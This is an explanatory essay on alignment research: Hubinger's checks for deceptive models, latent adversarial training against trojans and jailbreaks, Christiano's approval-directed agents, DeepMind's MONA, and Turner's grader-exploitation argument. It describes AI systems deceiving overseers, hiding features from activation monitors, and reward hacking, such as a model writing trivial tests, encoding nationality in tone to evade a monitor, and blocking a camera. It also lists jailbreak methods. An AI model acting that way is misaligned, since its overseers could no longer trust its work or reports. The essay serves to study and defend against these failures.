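Another commenter on the post argued that the adversary has a harder job than the model. Proposing something is usually much harder than checking it. A proof, for example, may take years to find and an hour to verify. The adversary has to think of the signed licence in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it arrives, and may not even "know" beforehand that it would behave badly.

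The commenter reported discussing this objection with Hubinger, which narrowed it. If a model is waiting for a particular trigger, something in it must already represent that trigger, so in a sense the model has already proposed it. An adversary that can read the model's internals only has to find the trigger there. The objection still applies when the model has no plan yet. Hubinger calls one such case suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because of a gap in its reasoning or knowledge, and would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer can't find a plan the model hasn't made, so she would have to predict what it would decide in circumstances neither of them has met.

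The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without having to find one. It treats the search by a red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it, as a process D that produces inputs with various probabilities. The goal is to estimate P_D(C(M(x))), the chance that an input from D leads to catastrophic behaviour. Even a search that has found nothing may have a small chance of success, which matters for a system that will run many times. This is close to Hubinger's use of probabilities, but D must be a process that can produce inputs, whereas a pseudo-input may describe something no available process could produce.

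### What the overseer has to know

The adversary, the checker and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), which contains M, so the scheme relies on the model to help inspect itself. Hubinger divides this difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably if M does. The oversight problem is how an acceptable Amp(M) can make an unacceptable M acceptable.

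To address the recursion problem, Hubinger suggests that the human could work with an older version of the model that people already trust. Suppose a new model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it could deceive an overseer who uses the old one. After 999 steps, the overseer inspects the model from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change to bad behaviour, and so on. If bad behaviour persists once it appears, about ten inspections will find where it started, and the developers can retrain from just before that point. But the method works only if someone knows roughly how many steps are safe.

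The overseer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because she can refuse to call it safe until she understands it. A dangerous model passes only if she is wrongly convinced that it is safe. But a safe model will also fail if nobody can follow how it works. Hubinger thinks the most critical condition is that some model performs well, is safe, and is transparent enough for Amp(M) to verify that it is safe. Developers must also be able to find that model without too much trouble.

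He concludes that Amp(M) needs to know more about M than M does, at least on questions relevant to safety. He sees little chance that the approach will work, at least as he describes it, if nobody can develop the tools for this. The human's ability to split up questions isn't enough by itself, because asking one copy of the model what another would do in 2030 helps little if neither knows.

### Adding the check to the ratings

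Hubinger's 2020 survey describes two ways to combine the check with approval. The developers can train on two signals, one to raise the overseer's rating and one to lower her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They can also combine both into one rating, since a judgement about safety is itself a kind of approval.

A simple combined rating is the original score minus five times the estimated probability of catastrophe. If the persuasive false answer from the earlier example scores 0.95 with a 10% estimate, its combined rating is 0.45. The sound answer, at 0.80 with a 1% estimate, gets 0.75. The false answer now rates lower, but only because the overseer noticed something suspicious about it.

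The estimate also has to differ from one answer to another. If she gives the model as a whole a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, every answer loses 0.5. Under REINFORCE, subtracting the same amount from every rating doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. She would have to connect her estimate to particular answers, perhaps by inspecting the computations behind each one. Otherwise the developers would need another way to calculate how changes to the parameters affect her estimate.

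Hubinger contrasts this arrangement with intermittent oversight, in which the overseer inspects the model between periods of training. By then, the model may already be deceptive and hiding it. Training on the check throughout could provide what he calls a "consistent gradient away from deception". If an update moved the model slightly towards deception, the check would correct it before the model was skilled enough to conceal the change. This works only if the check detects the early stages of deception, which may look harmless.

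### Why verify myopia?

Hubinger would rather have the overseer enforce a simpler condition that rules out deception than have to recognise every form of it. His main candidate is myopia. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its output by some fixed standard, such as how highly the overseer would rate it, rather than for the output's consequences.

The drug-study model has a non-myopic reason to behave well in training. If it reported its plan, the developers would change the model, and it could not hide side effects later. A model that cares only about the rating of its current answer gains nothing from a deception that would benefit it next year. The overseer therefore needs to find out whether the model considers later consequences when it chooses an answer, and doesn't need to think of the signed licence. According to one commenter, Hubinger came to prefer this version of the check,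 which inspects a property of the model directly and doesn't use pseudo-inputs.

Approval suits the myopia condition because each rating covers a single step. Myopic training doesn't directly reward the model for planning ahead, but the model might still learn to care about the future, so someone has to check whether it has. Hubinger notes that verifying myopia in this setting could produce approval-directed agents. Such an agent would still have a motive to give the reviewer a persuasive false answer, since the payoff is immediate.

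Myopia may not be easy to verify in a large network. A model advising on drug trials, for example, has to predict the consequences of an answer when the question asks for them. The overseer has to distinguish this model from one that chooses its answer to bring those consequences about, and both would do much of the same computation.

### How a model could pass without being safe

Hubinger's survey raises two worries about training on the check. One is that the model may overfit to it. After enough training, the model's internals may look safe to the overseer without meeting the condition, because training favoured whatever passed the check. Researchers have since found that models can learn to hide problems from monitors that read their internal activations.

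A reader had raised a similar concern in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post. Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't actively trying to trick the overseer, so he saw the problem as ordinary overfitting, which he thought was solvable.

His other worry, from the survey, weakens that reply for approval-based training. This training directly rewards M for fooling the human into approving its work, so M may practice fooling her long before it has any long-term plan to deceive. A model that has learned which omissions she overlooks in a drug study may use the same skill when she asks how the model works. Hubinger thinks M could become more prone to deception and hide more facts during oversight. Imitative amplification doesn't directly reward fooling her, so the same safety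 check may be less reliable when developers use it with ratings.

FAR AI made a related argument in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023). A system has more incentive to exploit a helper, such as a reward model, when the helper supplies the signal that trains it. Exploitation is less likely when the system is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as when an interpretability tool only checks a finished model for a hidden objective. Relaxed adversarial training gives up some of that independence so that it can act before training is finished.

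The rating and the check are also not two separate safeguards, because the same human, with the same helpers, provides both. Dung and Mai point out that how well layered protection works depends on how correlated the failures of the layers are. If neither the human nor the helpers understand why patients leaving a trial early would distort its results, the false answer gets a high rating and probably a clean safety report.

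Hubinger also suggests that approval might improve the check, because ratings may train M to give more useful information than imitation would. Amp(M) is only as good as the help M gives, so the reviewer could then have better help when she looks for signs of danger. This benefit depends on her being able to tell useful help from help that only seems useful, so it is most plausible where she can test what the copies of M tell her. For example, if a copy claims that some part of the network verifies signatures, she could disable that part and see what changes.

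### Latent adversarial training

The closest practical relative of the scheme is latent adversarial training, which uses a calculation as the adversary. As a neural network processes an input, each layer passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. The calculation alters these numbers directly, so it doesn't need a signed licence if it can change the activations to what they might be after the model had verified one.

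Casper and colleagues thank Christiano and Hubinger for their posts on the subject. They split a network into a first part, f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part, g, which turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here y is the correct output, L measures how far the model's output is from y, and δ is the change to the activations. The adversary picks the δ of size at most ε that makes L as large as possible, and training adjusts the parameters θ to keep L small despite that change. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula but adds δ to the input.

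To test the method, the researchers planted eight hidden triggers, or trojans, in each model, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. On image classification, they also tried 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used. They scored each method on how well it combined ordinary accuracy with robustness. Latent training improved this score 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans set off by a small patch in the image. Its advantage was only 1.5% for trojans set off by natural features of the image, and about 1% on text classification.

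The results on text generation were mixed. In a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same trojans, latent training removed them better with one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did better with another. Under some settings, either method made the trojans more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable and harder to configure. That is a serious drawback for a safety check, because developers who don't know the trigger can't tell whether they have chosen good settings.

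Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary searches for the change in activations that makes a particular harmful output most likely, rather than just pushing the model away from the correct output. They then train the model to refuse despite that change. In one experiment, they compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3: the original, one with extra training in refusing harmful requests, and one whose refusal training also included adversarial changes to the activations and to the numbers that represent the input words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each version.

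| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search for added text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatic search for added text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
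| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The adversarial version used nine times as much computation as refusal training alone and lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 0.639 to 0.613. On an older model, it did as well as or better than a leading defence on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The attack figures may be too high, since the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but the researchers could still find prompts by hand that got past the training.

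Their claim about hidden triggers is more relevant here. They report that targeted latent training removed backdoors, another name for trojans, more effectively even when they didn't give it the trigger, and they suggest that it solves the sleeper agent problem. That suggestion goes further than the experiment supports, because the developers still needed at least a vague description of the harmful response. Nobody suspects that the drug-study model will hide side effects, so nobody would know to train against that behavior.

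Researchers are still working on the problem of models that behave differently in tests. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a list of research areas in learning theory that links to Hubinger's 2019 post. An October 2025 post on steering evaluation-aware models to act as though they are deployed also links to it.

Like Christiano's relaxation, latent adversarial training lets the adversary explore situations that nobody can construct, because many altered activations correspond to no real input. The limit on the size of the change, ε, plays roughly the same role as the restriction on pseudo-inputs. With no limit, the adversary could force almost any model to misbehave, and passing would be impossible. If the limit is too small, the adversary might never reach the activations that a signed licence would produce. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a change is hard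 to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way.

Latent training has no overseer like the one in Hubinger's scheme, who estimates how likely a situation is and judges whether the model's behaviour in it would be acceptable, including behaviour that nobody has seen before. Instead, developers supply examples of good outputs, and in the targeted version also bad ones, and the adversary follows the gradient. This can make a model less likely to produce kinds of harm that people already know how to label. But it doesn't help the reviewer with a subtly misleading drug study, because someone has to recognise the study as misleading before it can serve as a bad example.

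## The case for an agent that acts on its overseer's approval

In a 2014 essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, Christiano argued for building approval-directed agents. He suggested that a useful machine might not need to pursue goals of the kind usually discussed in AI safety. Most people thinking about the subject at the time assumed that advanced machines would have such goals, and asked how to make them agreeable to humans. Hubinger thought that checking a model for myopia could produce approval-directed agents.

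In his example, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh would rate highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur only predicts his ratings. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, a team of assistants or the benefit of hindsight.

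Suppose Arthur plays chess. A program whose goal is to win plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think is best. If the winning move is a queen sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder, Arthur won't play it. Arthur also can't play a good move that it fails to find. Christiano concludes that the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

He suggested raising this limit by having Hugh rate Arthur's small choices about which lines of play to examine, rather than his final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices and the imagined Hugh thinks carefully about each one, the system could be much smarter than Hugh.

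But the limit applies only to how good Arthur's decisions can be, so they can still be bad. Christiano writes that Arthur acts only when the action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur cares only about Hugh's rating, though, any action that Hugh would rate highly looks good to Arthur too. The flawed drug study that the reviewer would rate 0.95 passes this test.

Hugh's way of rating also matters when he knows more than Arthur. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh should instead rate actions by what Arthur could have known beforehand, or make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give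 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for an unnecessary detour and 1 for a necessary one. The detour's expected rating is then slightly above 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

### Judging actions instead of futures

Judging outcomes would be a much bigger job for Hugh than judging actions. Whoever defines the goal of a very powerful agent must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the whole future the agent might bring about. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano says this would probably require people to learn things humanity doesn't yet know and to settle every open question about what they value. He argues that the overseer needs to know only what an AI system knows to judge an action well enough to guide it.

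He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. After years of study, Hugh might discover that it is in box B. Arthur can't predict that discovery from its own evidence, so it chooses box A whether it is predicting Hugh's eventual answer or the diamond's location. An overseer with the same evidence and thinking time as Arthur can guide this choice as well as one who knows the truth.

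This requirement is still hard to meet. If Arthur knows why patients left the drug trial and Hugh doesn't, Hugh's ratings may favour the wrong answer. Christiano considers it an open question whether people can use AI assistants to understand everything their systems understand.

The overseer and agent may be able to improve together. Arthur, the agent, could advise Hugh, the overseer, on how to choose a better overseer, help him while he rates, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expected this process to end up where people want it to, provided that the simple early overseers approve of stronger ones and can recognise a real improvement. One reader of his essay inferred that the overseer may need to be only slightly smarter than the agent, as long as the agent has no information hidden from the overseer. People could then start with an ordinary human and a weak AI system instead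 of an extremely wise overseer.

### When something goes wrong

Christiano also thought that approval-directed agents would "fail gracefully". If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially, the agent, Arthur, would just do mediocre work. Christiano expected people to notice the mistake quickly unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. An agent with slightly wrong goals, by contrast, might work against its users and hide the problem from them. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of Arthur's intelligence goes to waste, but people can fix this by trial and error.

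Whether this is right depends on how Arthur looks for actions. If it compares a few ordinary study plans, a careless Hugh gets a mediocre one. But if it searches widely for whatever a careless reader would rate highest, it may find a plan whose flaws are the ones Hugh overlooks, even though he never intended for them to be hidden.

The claim that approval-direction avoids "lock-in" is easier to accept. Designers of a goal-directed agent may have to commit in advance to particular goals, a theory of how to make decisions, and assumptions about what is probable. If they choose badly, the agent might never correct the error. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, needs few such commitments because it can ask what Hugh, its overseer, would approve of in each new situation. Arthur will also look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to, and can even change its overseer. One reader worried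 that a manipulator might talk Hugh into handing over the role of overseer.

Arbital's later essay applies the same reasoning to shutting a system down. If Hugh firmly tells Arthur to turn off, Hugh will probably rate turning off above continuing, even if Arthur believes it could serve him better by staying on. Hugh would give a very low rating to a plan to take his brain apart to learn his preferences more accurately, and Arthur can predict that without a sophisticated theory. These are strong examples because Hugh understands the actions and their drawbacks. The drug study is harder because the reviewer would overlook what makes the plan bad.

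### Reasoning steps that Hugh would approve of

Christiano wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Christiano answered that Arthur's internal decisions could also be approval-directed.

The idea of internal approval-direction began with a different problem. Arthur has to do calculations to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might choose each calculation because it helps with the prediction. Arthur would then still have an internal goal. Under internal approval-direction, Arthur instead does a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it.

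In the drug study, an agent might find the 0.95 plan by listing the biases that the reviewer doesn't check for and testing which gives the cleanest result. She would disapprove of that reasoning, so an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't carry it out, even though she would have liked the resulting plan. She might approve of the same list if the agent made it to warn her, so she has to know what the step is for to rate it correctly. Steven Byrnes's 2026 version of approval-direction also relies on an agent that finds trickery unappealing, though he looks for the source of that aversion in the agent's motives.

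An agent can't choose every step of its computation by asking whether Hugh would approve. A program copies a number from one memory location to another because that is its next instruction. If it first had to work out whether Hugh would approve, that would involve more copying, and it would never finish. Christiano replies that goal-directed agents also rely on simple routines that don't refer to the goal. An agent can still be approval-directed if its designers, or a learning process, chose its routines because they lead to actions that Hugh approves of.

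One reader couldn't see how this avoids errors in Hugh's ratings instead of just moving them one level down. Small steps probably give an agent less room to mislead him than a finished plan. But there are many more of them, and a series of steps that each look reasonable may still lead to a bad outcome.

In Arbital's follow-up essay, Christiano distinguishes two standards for internal decisions. Under the first, every internal decision is made to raise V(a), which is how good the overseer would, on reflection, consider the system's final action a. Under the second, each internal decision i has its own function, V_i, which ranks the options available at that point. Christiano prefers separate functions where people can build them. He describes backpropagation, which assigns each part of a neural network its share of the credit for a result, as a simple way to get from V to the V_i. If backpropagation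 is too crude to capture the details of the V_i, training may fall back on the first standard.

This is a problem for approval-based amplification, where a single rating of the finished answer also strengthens any computation that found a gap in the reviewer's checks. Christiano wasn't very worried about the first standard, partly because he expected bad actions to get bad scores. But internal approval-direction is supposed to help when bad actions get good scores, so that reason doesn't apply in the cases where it is needed.

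### Christiano's own doubts

In his original essay, Christiano was pessimistic about producing approval-directed agents by black-box search, which tries many possible agents and selects them by their behaviour without looking inside. Data on approval is scarce. The designers don't control the internal workings of the selected agent, and it might aim at whatever measure of approval guided the search. And an agent that maximizes approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them pursue it reliably. Christiano thought that scarce data and unreliable behaviour outside tests would also be problems for goal-directed designs.

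He later added a note saying that he no longer agreed with the section's conclusions. He now thought people could probably build approval-directed agents with a powerful black-box search or with stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small parameter changes. His main priority had become to handle this case or understand exactly what stood in the way.

Explaining approval to Arthur is easy if Arthur understands ordinary language, because the designers can describe the rating they have in mind. It is harder if Arthur has to learn what approval means from examples of Hugh's ratings. Christiano had felt less comfortable with this harder case and said he wouldn't use it where the stakes were high. In a later note, he wrote that he now hoped to align systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that these most resemble the harder case.

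Arbital's copy of the 2014 essay ends with the problems he wanted to study next.

- Approval-directed agents may be less useful than goal-directed ones unless the overseer is extremely powerful. He was cautiously optimistic about this.
- Designers might not be able to define approval by examples if they and the agent don't already share a vocabulary. He was cautiously optimistic here too.
- It may be unrealistic to build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He called this probably the most important question, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI develops.

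Christiano also listed several smaller worries. If Hugh thought for a very long time, his priorities might change or he might become convinced that he was living in a simulation, which is one reason to imagine him thinking for only a few hours at his desk. If the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, that overseer would have a reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and fix the error. Someone else might also enter false ratings in Hugh's name. Christiano was less concerned that Arthur might fail to work out what Hugh approves of, because even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of losing control, and Arthur could ask Hugh when in doubt.

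About a year later, Christiano added a concern that applies directly to training on ratings. An agent that cares about ratings may choose actions that distort Hugh's judgement as soon as he looks at them. It has no reason to manipulate him through an action's effects in the world, because the rating depends on how the action looks when someone shows it to him. Christiano noted that some safety researchers considered the risk of distorted judgement a deal-breaker.

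### Rewarding one step at a time

Part of Christiano's case is that Hugh can judge single actions, so Arthur never gets credit for a long scheme that Hugh doesn't understand. In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this part into a training method and tested it in three small environments. They say that Christiano's 2014 proposal had a similar aim, which they formalized and made testable.

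MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two of its steps to work together. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such strategies because it gives an early step credit for the rewards that come later. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that satisfies

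π(s_i) = argmax over a of [ r(s_i, a) + E v(s_{i+1}) ]

Here s_i is the situation at step i, a is an action, r is the immediate reward, and E v(s_{i+1}) is the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces that last term with an approval score:

π(s_i) = argmax over a of [ r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a) ]

r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement instead of from rewards it later receives.

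For example, suppose a model first proposes a rule for which patients to count in the drug study, and later analyses the data under that rule. The reviewer rates each step.

| Rule | Rating of the rule | Rating of the later analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who started | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Count only those who finished | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the second rule because it leads to a cleaner result that the reviewer likes. MONA favours the first because the model learns which rule to propose only from her ratings of the rules themselves, 0.80 for the first and 0.70 for the second. This works even if the reviewer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as she finds the second rule slightly less sensible than the first when she looks at it by itself. If she rated the second rule 0.90, MONA would teach the model to propose it, as ordinary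 reinforcement learning does.

The paper includes a proof that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive, when it acts, to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The researchers point out that this still leaves an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

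### Code, loans and boxes

In each environment, the researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave both methods the same feedback. In the two environments with language models, the only difference between the methods was whether later rewards also counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed, with a penalty for long programs. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and they think this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

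After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests, each with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it switched to programs that return a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorts the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

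In an interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA wouldn't also learn to write trivial tests, since they are correct. Lindner said that a perfect rater of correctness would score trivial and good tests about the same, so training would not push the model towards either. He expected the model's initial habits to keep it writing good tests. In the actual experiment, he thought the rater probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, despite its instructions. So the result depends partly on a rater with a vague preference against ten identical tests. Lindner considers such a rater a reasonable model of a human overseer.

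In the second environment, a model decided whether to approve loans. It first summarized an application, then decided from the summary alone. The data was rigged so that an applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always predicted the correct answer, while their income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Each right decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

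The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary was favourable when the application said she was Welsh and doubtful when it said she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

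In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, so the experiment is better evidence that later rewards can teach a hidden code than that the monitor caused the model to invent one.

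The third environment was a grid, usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The researchers based approval for each move on how well an agent that pushed in only one box would do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera wouldn't help that agent, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

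They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from 1 to 50. At one step, which is MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. At long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons, which Lindner roughly illustrated as 5 to 15 steps. He also called random errors fairly benign, because an overseer's mistakes may instead systematically favour the first step of a hack.

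The researchers also tested whether MONA works only by steering the agent away from discovering the hack. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the behaviour about as quickly as a new agent learned the right one, so MONA's rewards can also undo a hack that the agent already knows.

The main results exclude a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning cheaply. The agents tried various forms of collusion, such as signalling their limits through their opening bids, but never settled on one. Multi-step hacking is therefore possible but not inevitable under ordinary training, and experiments can't show a benefit from MONA where such hacking doesn't occur.

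### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval in MONA by how safe they expect them to be. The safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task herself and approve a step if it would help her. This limits the method to tasks she is able to finish. She can instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. The least safe way is to wait for the final result and pass the reward back to earlier steps, which makes MONA identical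 to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their ranking also covers an overseer who consults a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works. An amplified overseer could have the same problem if copies of the model tell her that a step will succeed without explaining how.

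Filan described the dangerous case as one where the overseer can tell that a step will lead to a high reward but can't tell that it will do so in a bad way. An overseer who can tell neither gives the step no special credit, and one who can tell both disapproves of it. Lindner agreed that the dangerous case was a problem, but found it hard to think of realistic examples where a person imagining the future would foresee the high reward but not the bad way of reaching it. Amplification might make such cases more common, since helpers who are good at predicting success may be worse at explaining it.

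Richard Ngo made a related objection to myopic training in 2020. In his example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the human rates it by imagining the finished book. Even if the book would be pro-AI propaganda, the human would approve of the paragraph if he failed to recognise the propaganda or expected the book to sell well. Lindner accepts that such a strategy could be optimal even under MONA, but replies that training is much less likely to find it, because the early steps have to look good to the human before the scheme succeeds.

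*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) reproduces the box-pushing environment and adds learned approval to study how MONA's safety depends on the way designers construct approval. It is useful to isolate that question, but a small grid doesn't contain persuasive arguments, so the experiment can't show how an overseer would handle them.

### The cost in performance

MONA gives up some ability in exchange for safety. If the approval were perfect, a MONA agent would be as good as the best possible agent. If the approval reflects how an imperfect expert would continue after each action, the agent will earn at least as much expected reward as the expert, because it can always choose the expert's action and departs from it only when another action scores higher. This is an advantage over imitation. But ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more, since it can also learn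 good strategies that no overseer understands.

The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, and MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was too pessimistic. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once it was played, and a team of experts with time to look ahead might have approved of it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and expects the method to work well for research proposals, which he finds easier to judge than to come up with.

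Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance either. The paper describes a choice between two paths, and Lindner recalled rewards that fit it. The upper path pays +1, then −10, then +100, and the lower path pays −1, then +10, then −100. An agent that considers one step takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that considers two steps takes the lower path, because the first two rewards total 9 there and −9 on the upper path, and it ends with −91. A myopic agent can likewise carry out a multi-step reward hack by accident, if the first step looks good for other reasons. The researchers therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step hacking, though they think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than those found by deliberate search.

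The MONA team didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable. Lindner said the team had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but didn't achieve them, partly because it was hard to train language models on long tasks when the project began.

### How much fits into one step

MONA changes very little for a single answer. Lindner points out that ordinary training on human feedback is already close to MONA, because it usually optimizes one response at a time. The version of approval-based amplification described earlier does the same. MONA's extra protection matters when a system works for many steps, such as when an agent carries out a research project and the reviewer rates each hour of work instead of the final result.

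A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a single step can be long. In the programming task, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, in each step. With that much space, the agent could write a detailed but flawed study plan, defend its flaws persuasively and get the 0.95 in one step, and MONA would reward it. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't solve single-step reward hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear. Turner's later objection about rich sets of possible actions also applies here.

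Designers can make the steps shorter. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up something that people couldn't undo, and he imagines amplified oversight helping the human judge each step. Shorter steps give the agent less room for deception, but the overseer has to rate more of them, and each one's purpose is harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues say the right length for a strongly superhuman system is uncertain and might be very short.

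Whatever the step size, MONA controls what training rewards, not what the agent ends up wanting. Lindner agreed with Filan that the method is mostly about outer alignment. A model might start out wanting something bad and still behave well throughout training, and MONA isn't designed to prevent this. The paper similarly warns that a model that has acquired a "character" of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training didn't encourage.

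## The case against: an agent that wants high ratings looks for the grader's errors

Alex Turner's objection to approval-based amplification concerns what the trained agent wants, a question MONA leaves open. He made the objection in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, and extended it in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

Turner's usual example is an AI system that people want to make an enormous number of diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, scores each plan by how many diamonds it seems likely to produce. The designers have to find a good enough grader and train the actor to look for whatever plan the grader scores highest. Turner thinks that even if they managed both, the system would still not care about diamonds.

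1. The agent's final goal is to find plans that the grader scores highly.
2. Some bad plans would score higher than any good plan.
3. A capable enough agent will find some of these bad plans.
4. So a capable agent will choose a bad plan, and the better it is aligned to the grader, the harder it will search for the grader's errors.

In the drug study, the reviewer would give 0.95 to the flawed plan and 0.80 to the sound one. An agent that wants high ratings for their own sake has no reason to regret the flaw or report it. It doesn't need to wish the reviewer harm to exploit her mistakes, because it looks for high scores and her mistakes produce the highest ones.

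If the reviewer can't rate a plan above 1, a good plan might reach that maximum. Turner accepts that this is possible, but he expects many bad plans to reach it too. An agent that cares only about the score would then have no reason to prefer the good plan.

### How a wide search finds mistakes

Turner considers this a case of the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the highest-rated of several options, that option is often worse than it looked, because overrated options are more likely to be rated highest. The effect gets stronger as the number of options grows.

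Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a flaw that the reviewer would miss. She would rate such a plan 0.95 and every other plan 0.80 or less. An agent that draws three plans at random and picks the one she would rate highest has a 0.03% chance of picking a flawed plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, with 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.9%.

An agent that understands the reviewer can work out what she forgets to check and write a plan that exploits the omission. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that the chance of an exploit also depends on how much computation the system can use to develop one.

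A standard remedy is to be more sceptical of very high ratings, using an estimate of how good plans usually are and how much ratings vary. But if that estimate has large flaws, a wide enough search will find plans that exploit those too.

People mostly avoid the worst of this problem because they consider few plans. Turner imagines choosing between three research directions for the next month and being grumpy when he considers the second. He might reject the best option for a bad reason, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

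### Two children

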